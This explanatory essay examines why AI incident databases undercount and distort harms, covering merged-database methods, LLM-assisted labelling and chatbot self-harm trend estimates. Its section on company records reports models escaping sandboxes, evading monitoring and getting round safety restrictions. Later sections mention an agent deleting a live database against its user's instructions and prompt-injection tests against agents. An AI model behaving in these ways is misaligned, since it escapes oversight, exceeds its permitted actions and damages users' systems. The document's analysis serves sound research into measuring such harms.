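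Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, used military records from Afghanistan to test whether phone coverage makes attacks more likely to be reported. The records contain almost all insurgent attacks, and Weidmann coded which ones had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear. In a summary for the journal's website, Weidmann writes that phones appear to increase violence in the news data but appear to have no effect in the military records. In the article's abstract, Weidmann is more cautious and attributes the apparent effect "partly" to reporting.

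This comparison measures what predicted press coverage. A companion study, which Weidmann described on the political science website Good Authority, instead tested how accurately the press described attacks it had covered. It matched 1,077 events from news-based data with the same events in the military records. Because the study looked only at covered attacks, that number can't be used to calculate the share of all attacks that the press covered.

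Most researchers have no military records, so Weidmann also proposed a test that needs only the news data. Reporters will hear about an attack that kills 20 people whether or not anyone nearby has a phone. If an apparent effect of phones on violence comes from uneven reporting, it should shrink as the analysis is limited to increasingly severe attacks. It did shrink when Weidmann applied the test to an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa.

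The test isn't conclusive, because phones might really help insurgents more with small ambushes than with large bombings, which would produce the same pattern. Severe attacks are also rare, so estimates based on them are imprecise. Hollenbach and Pierskalla, who wrote the African study, have since published their own reassessment. *Supplementary Appendix for "A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data"* (2017) adds further models and simulations.

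The problem extends beyond Afghanistan and phones. In *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest*, Shaver compares news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. Which events the press missed depended on the intensity of the violence, the weapons used, the attackers and their targets. The press under-reported non-deadly violence, among other things. Shaver could not use the news-based data to reproduce results that economists had published from other records.

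### The same error with AI companies

Press coverage could create false relations in AI incident data in the same way. In an invented example, a famous company and an unknown one each have 500 incidents, 100 of them severe. Reporters cover 80% of each company's severe incidents, but they cover 40% of the famous company's minor incidents and only 5% of the unknown company's.

| | All incidents | Severe | In the press | Severe, in the press |
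|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous company | 500 | 100 (20%) | 240 | 80 (33%) |
| Unknown company | 500 | 100 (20%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

A researcher using the press reports would wrongly conclude that the famous company has more than twice as many incidents and that the unknown company's are far more often severe. Counting only the severe incidents gives 80 for each company, which correctly shows that they are equal. Weidmann's test looks at severe events for this reason, and anyone with reliable severity labels could try it on AI incidents.

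Uneven coverage can also hide a real relationship. Earl and colleagues describe a study of violence at protests in which correcting for selection increased the estimated effect. The standard corrections either give more weight to the kinds of events newspapers tend to miss or model each event's chance of coverage. Both require an independent list of events and assume that newspapers keep choosing stories in the same way.

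### Automated datasets that disagreed

Software that collects events from the news misses those the press didn't report, and it can also record events that never happened. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, *Science*, 2016) examined this by comparing GDELT, a multilingual news monitor, with ICEWS, a system developed with US government funding to give early warning of political crises.

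Across Latin America, the two systems' event counts had an average correlation of only 0.317. At that level, one system's counts explain about a tenth of the variation in the other's. The systems agreed better on large surges, such as the protests in Venezuela in early 2014, and on countries that Western newspapers cover often, such as Brazil. They also agreed better over weeks or months than over single days.

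The researchers then followed GDELT's links to the original articles to see whether the protests had taken place. According to Northeastern University, where one of them worked, only 21% of GDELT's protest events referred to real protests. ICEWS did better but often counted the same protest more than once.

When so many recorded events are false, even a large change in the number of real ones is hard to see. If 21 of 100 recorded protests are real, and the real ones double while the false ones stay the same, the total rises only to 121. The OECD's monitor uses language models that interpret text much better than GDELT's software did in 2016, so the 21% figure can't be used to estimate its error rate.

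### Six filters between a harm and a database

An AI incident faces more obstacles than a protest does. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that it has to pass before it appears in a public database. Suppose 1,000 people suffer harm from AI systems in separate incidents, and 70% of the remaining incidents pass each filter:

| Filter | What has to happen | Incidents left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
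| Detection | someone is able to notice the harm | 700 |
| Attribution | someone recognises it as an AI failure | 490 |
| Recording | someone makes a record, and the record survives | 343 |
| Disclosure | the record reaches someone who reports it | 240 |
| Capture | the database picks up the report | 168 |
| Scope | the report fits the database's definition | 118 |

No filter removes more than 30% of the incidents that reach it, yet the database ends up with 12% of the total. Differences in pass rates also compound. If 90% of one kind of incident and 60% of another pass each filter, 531 of the first kind and 47 of the second get through. A reader would see eleven times as many of the first, although both kinds were equally common. If the pass rate in the table rose from 70% to 75% at every filter, the count would grow from 118 to 178 without any additional harm.

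Mengesha and colleagues expect a fatal robotaxi collision to be publicly reported easily, since the harm is dramatic, the technology is obvious and a regulator investigates. At the other extreme, they give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. Nobody affected has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Between these extremes are incidents that people detect and record but later resist disclosing, such as terrorism-related incidents that officials keep quiet for national security reasons.

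The scope filter differs from the others because an incident outside a database's definition isn't missing from the database, just as the Madison concerts weren't missing from a list of protests. In the example, the 50 incidents this filter removes matter only to someone who wants a broader count.

Comparisons between newspapers and police files don't test the early filters, because protesters want to be noticed and a march is easy to recognize. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, may never learn that software read the application. The press may therefore cover far less than half of AI incidents of this kind, although the protest studies don't provide a way to estimate the share.

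Where no independent list exists, researchers can ask the coders. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2026) combines a survey of coders at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths in armed conflicts, with a statistical model. For each reported number of deaths, the model gives a range of plausible true numbers. The editors of an AI incident database could make similar estimates for each kind of harm. This would at least show the uncertainty, but editors would be judging events they had never seen. The credit-scoring case shows how little information they might have.

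### Crash reports as an independent list

Vehicles are one area of AI with an official list of incidents. Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. Mengesha and colleagues place vehicle crash filings in their most reliable class of evidence.

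When NHTSA first published the data in June 2022, it had received reports of 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems and 130 with automated driving systems in less than a year. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 962 incidents in AIID on 10 March 2025, covering every kind of AI and all years. One American regulator had thus heard about more than half that many vehicle crashes in under a year.

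This comparison is crude because the two lists have different rules. A driver-assistance crash can qualify for NHTSA's list if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact. Companies must also report crashes in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. Many of these crashes would fail AIID's test of causation.

A proper check would start with NHTSA's reports from a single year. Two people would apply AIID's definition to each crash, then search the database for the ones that qualify, using the date, the city and the make of car. Researchers could then calculate the capture rate, the share of qualifying crashes found in AIID, for each company and separately for fatal crashes, injuries and property damage. If AIID had 90% of the fatal crashes but 5% of the minor ones, its entries could support a statement about fatal crashes but not about crashes in general. If it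 had 30% of one company's injury crashes and 10% of another's, using it to compare the two companies would be misleading.

Searching in the other direction would also be useful, because NHTSA's list has gaps. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. Tesla's cars accounted for 273 of the first 392 driver-assistance crashes, and NHTSA warned that such differences in access to data make comparisons between manufacturers unreliable. As with phone coverage in Weidmann's study, a data connection makes an event more likely to be recorded.

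NHTSA's figures have other weaknesses. Companies can submit several reports about one crash and ask the agency to keep their description of it confidential. The agency doesn't verify every report before publishing it. The data also don't include miles driven, so crash rates can't be calculated from them alone. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed some of the reporting thresholds, which makes later counts hard to compare with earlier ones.

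Crashes leave wreckage and often a police report, so AIID probably captures a larger share of them than of most other kinds of incident. But even a perfect list of crashes would provide little information about AI in hiring, lending or welfare.

### What AI companies find in their own records

AI companies have records of incidents that outsiders can't see. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. The highest incident number in AIID that month was 1697. This comparison suggests but does not establish that the press misses well over 90% of AI incidents.

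The two numbers measure different things. Axios's headline refers to "security incidents", but the story describes cases in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". Examples include getting around safety restrictions, escaping a sandbox (an isolated test environment), hijacking a website and trying to avoid monitoring. The total includes both internal tests and real-world events, and both successful and failed attempts. In some tests, researchers were trying to make the models misbehave. Most incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

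The figure also comes from unnamed sources, who said the total could still grow. They described incidents under investigation, so the figure isn't a final count of confirmed cases.

AIID's editors would probably reject most of these incidents. A model that tries to leave a test environment and fails has harmed nobody, and often no real person or property was in danger. The OECD could count many of them as hazards. A few would qualify as incidents in either database, such as OpenAI's agents posting 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breaching an Australian government website. A comparison with AIID would need the number of such cases, which Mills's report doesn't give.

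Company records have one advantage over press reports because the company knows how often it ran the model. Mills's sources said Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 20,000 incidents in 400,000 runs, the rate would be 5%. Anthropic published an actual rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Those tests were adversarial, with tasks the model couldn't solve without escaping, so the 1.5% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

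Most of the incidents had been detected, attributed and recorded, but not disclosed. A company could help by publishing separate totals for tests and real use, attempts and successes, and harmless and harmful cases.

A public catalogue shows how much these distinctions matter. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, and recorded how each one came to light:

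| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security weakness disclosed to the vendor or by it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of all records, but in 89% of those in the first two rows. If researchers and vendors had disclosed twice as many weaknesses and demonstrations, with the same rate of harm among them, the overall share would have fallen to about 24%, even though the agents were no safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the 38% as a description of their collection, not as an estimate of risk.

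### Databases as collections of lessons

People who run incident databases can answer that they never meant to take a representative sample. Richards and colleagues explain that aviation inspired AIID, whose founders wanted engineers and product managers to learn from other people's failures rather than repeat them. A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, however many similar cases the press missed. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System similarly collects voluntary reports from pilots and others, and Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that these can't be used to estimate how often problems occur.

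Kumar and colleagues compared their registry of AI failures with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether an attacker can trick an AI agent with hidden instructions. Every test involves an attacker, but 92 of the failures in the registry did not. In one of these, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. A developer who relied only on InjecAgent would never test for that kind of failure, and the comparison reveals this gap without an estimate of how often such failures happen.

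The harder objection is that learning from incidents requires knowing their causes, which news stories seldom explain. Richards and colleagues accept this criticism and conclude that AIID has fallen short of its original purpose. They cite a study that identified 24 sources of risk in the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, but its author could draw on official investigations that most AI incidents never receive. AIID's editors have tried to fill the gap by recording companies' own accounts of what went wrong, but only 5.8% of new incidents had received such a response since that effort began.

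Richards and colleagues suggest another use for the database, which is to study how companies and lawmakers react to harm. They found that large technology companies often gave no formal response even when they had both built and operated the system, while deepfakes by unknown makers led to some of the strongest demands for new laws. They acknowledge that these patterns may not hold for all AI incidents. Their findings may also contain the error that Weidmann found, because press attention both brings an incident into the database and puts pressure on a company to respond. Incidents that companies dealt with quietly, without press attention, are missing from the data.

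The defence also fails when someone uses the counts to set priorities. A safety team that has time to prepare for five kinds of failure needs to know which ones are common or severe, and it can't learn which are common from a collection of lessons. Setting priorities and learning lessons also call for different ways of collecting incidents. An engineer could learn far more from the first documented case of a credit-scoring model that penalises postcodes than from the fiftieth cloned-voice scam. An editor who wants lessons should therefore look for unusual cases in places the press neglects, as Atherton did in Kosovo, even though this makes the totals less representative.

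## Three AI incident databases merged: 9,001 incidents

Combining databases can fill some of the gaps in each. But the same incident may appear in several databases, or several times in one, so counting entries overstates the number of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues combined AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor (AIM) as they stood in early September 2026, and tried to remove the duplicates. They counted 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016, of which 2,872 were in AIID or AIAAIC and the other 6,129 were only in AIM.

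*When AI Fails, What's Next?* used the same three databases but kept the duplicates between them. Its total of 9,705 entries (1,200 from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM) is similar to the 9,001, but it counts an incident in all three databases three times instead of once. Famous incidents are more likely to be in several databases, so they have more weight in any figure based on all the entries together. Shares calculated separately for each database avoid this problem.

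### From records to incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues follow AIID in counting one harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, together with any later lawsuits, fines or recalls. They applied this rule with software and a language model:

1. The software joins records that share an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. The model screens every AIM entry that no AIID or AIAAIC record covers. It keeps the entry only if harm occurred and an AI system contributed to it.
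3. The software groups records whose dates are within 45 days of each other and whose titles and summaries share distinctive words.
4. The model divides each group into separate incidents.
5. The model compares similar pairs of AIID and AIAAIC records, and pairs of groups that the earlier steps may have split by mistake. If it judges a pair to be the same incident, it repeats the comparison twice and the majority decides.

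The model is instructed to keep records separate when a match is uncertain, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This is reasonable, but it makes the total more likely to include duplicates than to omit incidents.

The 45-day limit seems to conflict with the rule about lawsuits. If AIM has one entry for a death in 2024 and another for the family's lawsuit in 2025, the two may never be in the same group unless they share an article or other stories link them. The dataset could then count the death twice.

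The screening also doesn't check whether a story describes a particular event. A story about a rise in deepfake scams reports real harm from AI, so it could pass. The model must then keep trend stories separate from individual cases, so the story could become its own incident. AIID has a milder version of this problem. Mengesha and colleagues note that its editors sometimes give related events one title when reporters treat them as a single story.

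AIID and AIAAIC records were not screened, so the merged dataset applies different definitions to different sources. For example, a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops is included if AIID recorded it as a near harm, but not if only AIM recorded it, as a hazard. AIAAIC's entries can be further from the OECD's definition. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue that two of them, smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft one, are not AI incidents.

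Allmendinger and colleagues don't report how many AIM entries the screening rejected, how many duplicates they merged, or how many incidents were in more than one database, but the share of AIM's incidents removed can be roughly estimated. If AIM grew at a constant rate between April and December, it had about 17,700 entries in early September. If 37% of those were hazards, the share when Mengesha and colleagues counted, about 11,100 were incidents. After screening and merging, 6,129 remained, so these steps would have removed about 45% of the entries AIM classified as incidents. Some of those were real incidents that AIID or AIAAIC also had, so 45% is not an error rate. The estimate also assumes that the researchers started with every entry in AIM.

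Even after these removals, AIM supplies 68% of the merged incidents. Any percentage calculated from the whole dataset therefore depends mostly on AIM.

### A quotation for every label

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) identifies only six compatible fields in AIID and AIAAIC, such as the title, the date and the system's developer. Because they could not simply reuse the databases' own labels, Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, relabel every incident with one codebook. The codebook covered the type of risk, who suffered the harm, which organisations provided and deployed the system, and whether the harm arose in the system itself, in people's use of it or in wider society (the "impact layer").

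The model had to support each label with a word-for-word quotation from the record or an article, and a label is void if its quotation isn't in the text. In one incident, in April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. For the risk type, the model quoted the statement that they "exploited a vulnerability in Meta's AI-powered support chatbot", which clearly supports the label for attacks on AI systems.

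This rule makes it harder for a model to invent facts and lets readers check the model's reasoning. It can't correct errors in the articles themselves, such as those in the early stories about the Spring crash.

On 100 incidents, Opus and one human coder had a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. That is high, but it is a single figure for several labels of differing difficulty. The paper doesn't state whether the human coder worked without seeing the model's answers, though it does for a similar check on company filings. If the coder could see each label with a supporting quotation, agreeing would have been easier than choosing a label independently.

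Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, independently coded a fixed 10% of the incidents, or about 900. The researchers compared the two models in three runs:

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Provider | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Impact layer | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| Deployer | 0.66 to 0.84 |

The deployer is hard to label partly because the word has a legal meaning. In the Instagram case, AIID lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, while the codebook counts only Meta, which ran the assistant. The codebook counts someone who sells deepfakes as a deployer, but not someone who makes one for private revenge, and it may be unclear from a news story which the person did. The range for this label is also wide. Since the sample was fixed, the spread probably comes from the models' inconsistency, and a single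 run could have made the labels look much better or worse.

People settled the disagreements between Opus and Sonnet, but Sonnet coded only a tenth of the incidents, so most of the published labels are Opus's first answers.

### When two models make the same mistake

High agreement between two models is good evidence of accuracy only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each model mislabels 100 of 1,000 incidents. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about only 10 incidents, and they might choose the same wrong label for six of those, so they agree on 816 incidents. If they instead make 50 identical mistakes and the rest fall on different incidents, they agree on 900. Each model is 90% accurate in both cases, but the second pair looks more reliable. If people then settled every disagreement correctly, six errors would remain in the first case and 50 in the second.

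Models share many mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was only about two percentage points higher when the models came from the same company and so might share training data and methods. It was also higher for more accurate models, so agreement between better models isn't necessarily more informative.

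*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found something similar with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one comparison, all four models failed the same six of 46 difficult science questions, and models from the two companies were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small, and science questions have known answers, unlike many questions about incidents. Still, both studies suggest that replacing Sonnet with another company's model would help only a little. MIT's pilot compared models from four companies with people, which is a better check in principle, but it used only ten incidents.

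Opus and Sonnet also shared a codebook, and its rules can make them agree even when facts are missing. A fake political video counts as misuse of AI if a campaign, state or named political group made or spread it. If nobody has identified who was behind a single fake, it goes under "false or misleading information". If a campaign secretly made that fake, two models that follow the rule will agree on the wrong category.

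### When did the harm happen?

Each incident in the merged dataset has a record date, the date under which its database lists it. For AIM, this is the day the news report came out. The model also looked for a start date, when the harm began, and found one for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. For these, the record date was a median of 117 days after the start date. The gap was five days or less for a quarter of them and 485 days or more for another quarter.

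A gap of 485 days always moves an incident into a later calendar year. A gap of 117 days does so about a third of the time, if harms begin evenly through the year. At least a quarter of these incidents therefore have a record date in the wrong year, and the share may be a third or more.

The gaps are somewhat exaggerated because the study uses 1 January as the start date when only the year is known. A harm that began in October 2024 and reached the news that November would then have a gap of ten months instead of one. This rounding doesn't change the year, so a yearly chart based on start dates would still put that incident in the right year.

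Protest researchers have a similar problem with dates. Maney and Oliver's *Finding Collective Events* compared sources for one month of events in one city and found that news items appeared both before and after the events. Newspapers can announce a march in advance, but they can report harm from AI only after it has begun, so dating AI incidents by their news coverage makes them appear later than they were. AIM's four-day limit on collecting articles adds to this delay.

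Counting harms by start date corrects this but undercounts the most recent ones, because many have not yet reached the news. If every harm took as long to reach the news as these did, a quarter of those that began in May 2025 and half of those that began in mid-May 2026 would still have been missing when the researchers collected their data in early September. Counting by record date overstates the recent total, because it includes old harms that have only just become news.

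The merged dataset uses the start date if there is one and the record date otherwise, so a yearly chart would mix the two. If articles about recent incidents are more likely to state when the harm began, the share of incidents charted by start date would rise over time, which could distort the trend. Publishing one chart by start date and another by record date, with the number of incidents in each, would show how much the choice of date affects the trend.

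### Misuse: 43% or 8%

Allmendinger and colleagues collected the incidents to study what companies tell the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They could match only 21% of the 9,001 incidents to filings, because a match required a provider or deployer that files with the SEC, and suitable filings from before and after the incident. They found that half of the 1,901 matched incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either before or after the incident.

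The filter removed some kinds of incident much more often than others:

| Risk domain | Share of all 9,001 | Share of the 1,901 matched | Approximate share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 43% | 8% | 4% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 13% | 30% | 49% |

In 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the sources named no provider or deployer. A story about a cloned voice, for example, may not mention which software the scammer used. Of the other 2,122, only about 7% passed the filter, since many of those responsible don't file with the SEC. OpenAI, then a private company, was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. By contrast, when a Tesla crashes, reporters nearly always name the manufacturer, and Tesla files with the SEC.

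The filter makes sense for a study of company filings, but anyone who treated the matched incidents as a sample of AI harm would wrongly conclude that misuse is a minor problem next to technical failure. The 43% figure is not the true share of misuse either, because it depends on what the press covers, on AIM's large contribution, and on rules like the one for political fakes. MIT's tracker applies the same risk domains to AIID alone, and one of its pages listed the share as 35%.

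### What the overlap could reveal about missed incidents

If researchers published the overlap between the databases, others could use it to help estimate how many incidents all three had missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists, who catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch more. If few fish in the second catch are marked, there must be many fish in the lake. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* describes a proposal by the political scientists Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan to estimate the true number of events this way when reporting is incomplete.

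With two lists of incidents, the formula is:

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both lists

Suppose databases A and B each contain 100 incidents and have 40 in common. A then contains 40% of B's incidents. If A also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 100 / 0.4 = 250. Together they contain 160 different incidents, so 90 are in neither database.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Databases that rely on the same press coverage violate this assumption. Suppose 1,000 harms occurred, reporters covered 250 of them, and each database independently found 40% of those 250. This would produce the numbers in the example. The estimate of 250 would be correct for the harms that reporters covered, but it would miss the other 750.

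The estimate can also undercount the harms that did reach the press, because some get far more coverage than others. If 50 of the 250 are famous, each database might find 90% of those but only 27.5% of the other 200. Each would still hold 100 incidents, but the two would have about 56 in common, and the estimate would fall to 180.

Databases can also take incidents from one another. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in AIID by May 2024. In the first example, if one database had ten of the 40 shared incidents only because the other had submitted them, removing those ten from it would raise the estimate from 250 to 90 × 100 / 30 = 300.

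*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) shows how much this can matter in practice. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had two lists of people killed by police over eight years. Of these deaths, 1,681 were on both lists, 1,939 on only the first and 1,704 on only the second. The formula gives 3,620 × 3,385 / 1,681, or about 7,290. The bureau's own estimate, which it calculated separately for different groups of deaths, was 7,427.

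But 26 states had relied entirely on public media to find deaths for one of the lists, and deaths that attract reporters are probably easier for officials to record too. Lum and Ball therefore looked at killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had at least three lists per country and could estimate how much the lists depended on each other. Between 68% and 93% of the pairs of lists overlapped more than independent lists would. If the American lists were similarly dependent, police had killed about 10,000 people, and the estimated share of deaths missing from both lists rises from 28% to 47%.

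AIID, AIAAIC and AIM would give seven counts: incidents in each database alone, in each pair only, and in all three. A model that allows for dependence between each pair has seven unknown quantities, so it would fit the counts exactly and they could not be used to test it. It would also have to assume that no further dependence connects all three databases, although all three rely on the news.

Other errors would make the estimate too high. Allmendinger and colleagues' model keeps two records separate when the match is uncertain, which lowers the measured overlap. If it matched only 30 of the 40 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would rise from 250 to 333. Different definitions also raise the estimate, since a controversy that meets only AIAAIC's definition can never match an AIID incident. Researchers would therefore need to apply one definition to all the databases and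 check the matches by hand before using the formula.

The method would work better with lists that find incidents in different ways. For crashes, researchers could compare AIID with the companies' reports to the US road safety regulator, although a famous crash would still be more likely to appear on both lists. If the lists also recorded deaths, researchers could estimate how many people died in crashes missing from both lists. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) similarly uses several overlapping reporting systems to estimate the number of unreported incidents and how many migrants died in them.

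## From counts to trends: chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025

Articles about AI safety often quote yearly incident totals. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports 362 incidents in AIID for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. It also cites the OECD's monitor (AIM), which reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, and concludes that both databases show "a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents".

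Two other publications interpret the AIID totals in different ways, and the totals are compatible with both readings. United Nations University quotes them as a sign that trust in AI isn't keeping pace with its abilities. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the rise to wider use of AI. If wider use explains the rise, each use could have become safer even as the total grew.

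### Three factors in every count

A database's count of a harm is the product of three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × probability of being recorded

Exposure is the number of times the harm could have occurred. If people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot, one in 10,000 causes harm, and a database records 2% of the harmful ones, the database will contain 20 incidents.

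When the count changes from one year to the next, the changes in the three factors also multiply. AIID's total rose by a factor of 1.55, which could have happened in many ways:

| Exposure | Probability of being recorded | Harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | up 55% |
| tripled | unchanged | down 48% |
| tripled | doubled | down 74% |
| up 50% | halved | roughly doubled |

A rising count is therefore evidence of rising risk only if the other two factors are known or have stayed the same. The formula also leaves out false entries, duplicates, late lawsuits and AIM's change of method in November 2024, all of which can raise a count.

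Nobody can calculate the exposure behind AIID's total, since robotaxi miles, chatbot conversations and welfare decisions have no common unit. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Tech Policy Press), an adviser to one incident-monitoring project considers missing denominators the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, asked whether AI is getting safer on a "miles traveled basis", as road safety researchers do for cars. To answer that, researchers have to choose one kind of harm and one kind of exposure.

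### A question with a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues start with what they call a monitoring question. It names who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts, and over what period. Researchers then estimate exposure and harm for two periods and classify the change:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | mitigating | escalating |
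| Exposure falls | receding | concentrating |

They use a direct measurement if one exists, otherwise a combination of partial sources, and expert judgment if neither is available. They abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or behaviour, or failing to discourage them, so a conversation can count as harmful even if the user never comes to physical harm.

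### What the databases contained

A language model searched AIID and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It also estimated how many harmful events each entry covered. These estimates totaled two events for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Nearly all of that increase came from two entries. One covered an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. The other covered an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which measures exposure rather than how many users received a harmful reply. A third composite entry covered a warning from the American Psychological Association, and three more described safety tests. Without these entries, there were six individual cases for 2025, compared with two for 2024.

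The table adds the AIM figures mentioned earlier. The apparent growth depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harmful events estimated from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
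| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Both databases show a threefold rise in individual cases, but they draw on much of the same news, so neither independently confirms the other. The numbers are also very small. If cases occur independently, counts of two and six are compatible with anything from a halving of the underlying rate to a thirtyfold rise. The search tool is supposed to abstain if either period has fewer than three matches, and AIID had only two for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless cite the counts as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate.

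### From weekly users to harmful conversations

The main estimate doesn't use incident reports. It has four steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in the other months by assuming steady growth.
2. About 18% of those users were in the United States, and ChatGPT received roughly 60% to 75% of the web traffic to the main AI services. Scaling up gives 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
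3. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to every chatbot and every month, which gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that 60% of replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

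Harm per exposure was therefore 2.4 / 4 = 0.60 in 2024 and 4 / 12 = 0.33 in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, but the share of conversations that were harmful fell by 44%. (The paper inverts the ratio as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but it should be 1.7/3, or about 0.57 with these rounded figures.) The trend is classified as "mitigating" because exposure rose and harm per exposure fell.

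### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues give this classification a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". To calculate the weights, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random sets of values, mostly within those ranges, and classified each set, counting changes of less than about 5% as flat.

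With these inputs, harm per exposure falls in roughly 82% of the draws, rises in 14% and stays flat in the rest. The published weights are lower because the method penalises disagreement about the direction. It subtracts the 14% from the 82%, treats only the remaining 68% as classifiable, and divides that between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to their draws. On the researchers' assumptions, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore about 82%, not the published 58.6%.

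The assumptions affect the weights more than the penalty does. The factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgments, and the paper gives no formal method for choosing them. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the weight for "mitigating" would fall to about 39% and the weight for "unclassifiable" would rise to about 49%.

The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, as if their errors were unrelated, but the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a share of undesirable replies. If they had overestimated the number of users by 50%, both figures would be 50% too high and harm per exposure wouldn't change.

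### How much depends on OpenAI's tests

Harm is exposure times the share of undesirable replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% from step 4. The 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, with more weight on the later months because more people were using chatbots by then. The user numbers affect only those weights. If use had been equal in every month of 2025, the average would have been 0.40.

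The finding is therefore mostly a summary of how one company's models did on its own tests. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million harmful conversations are probably much too high. If the true rate was a tenth of the tested rate in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The downward trend would hold only if the models improved as much in ordinary conversations as in difficult ones.

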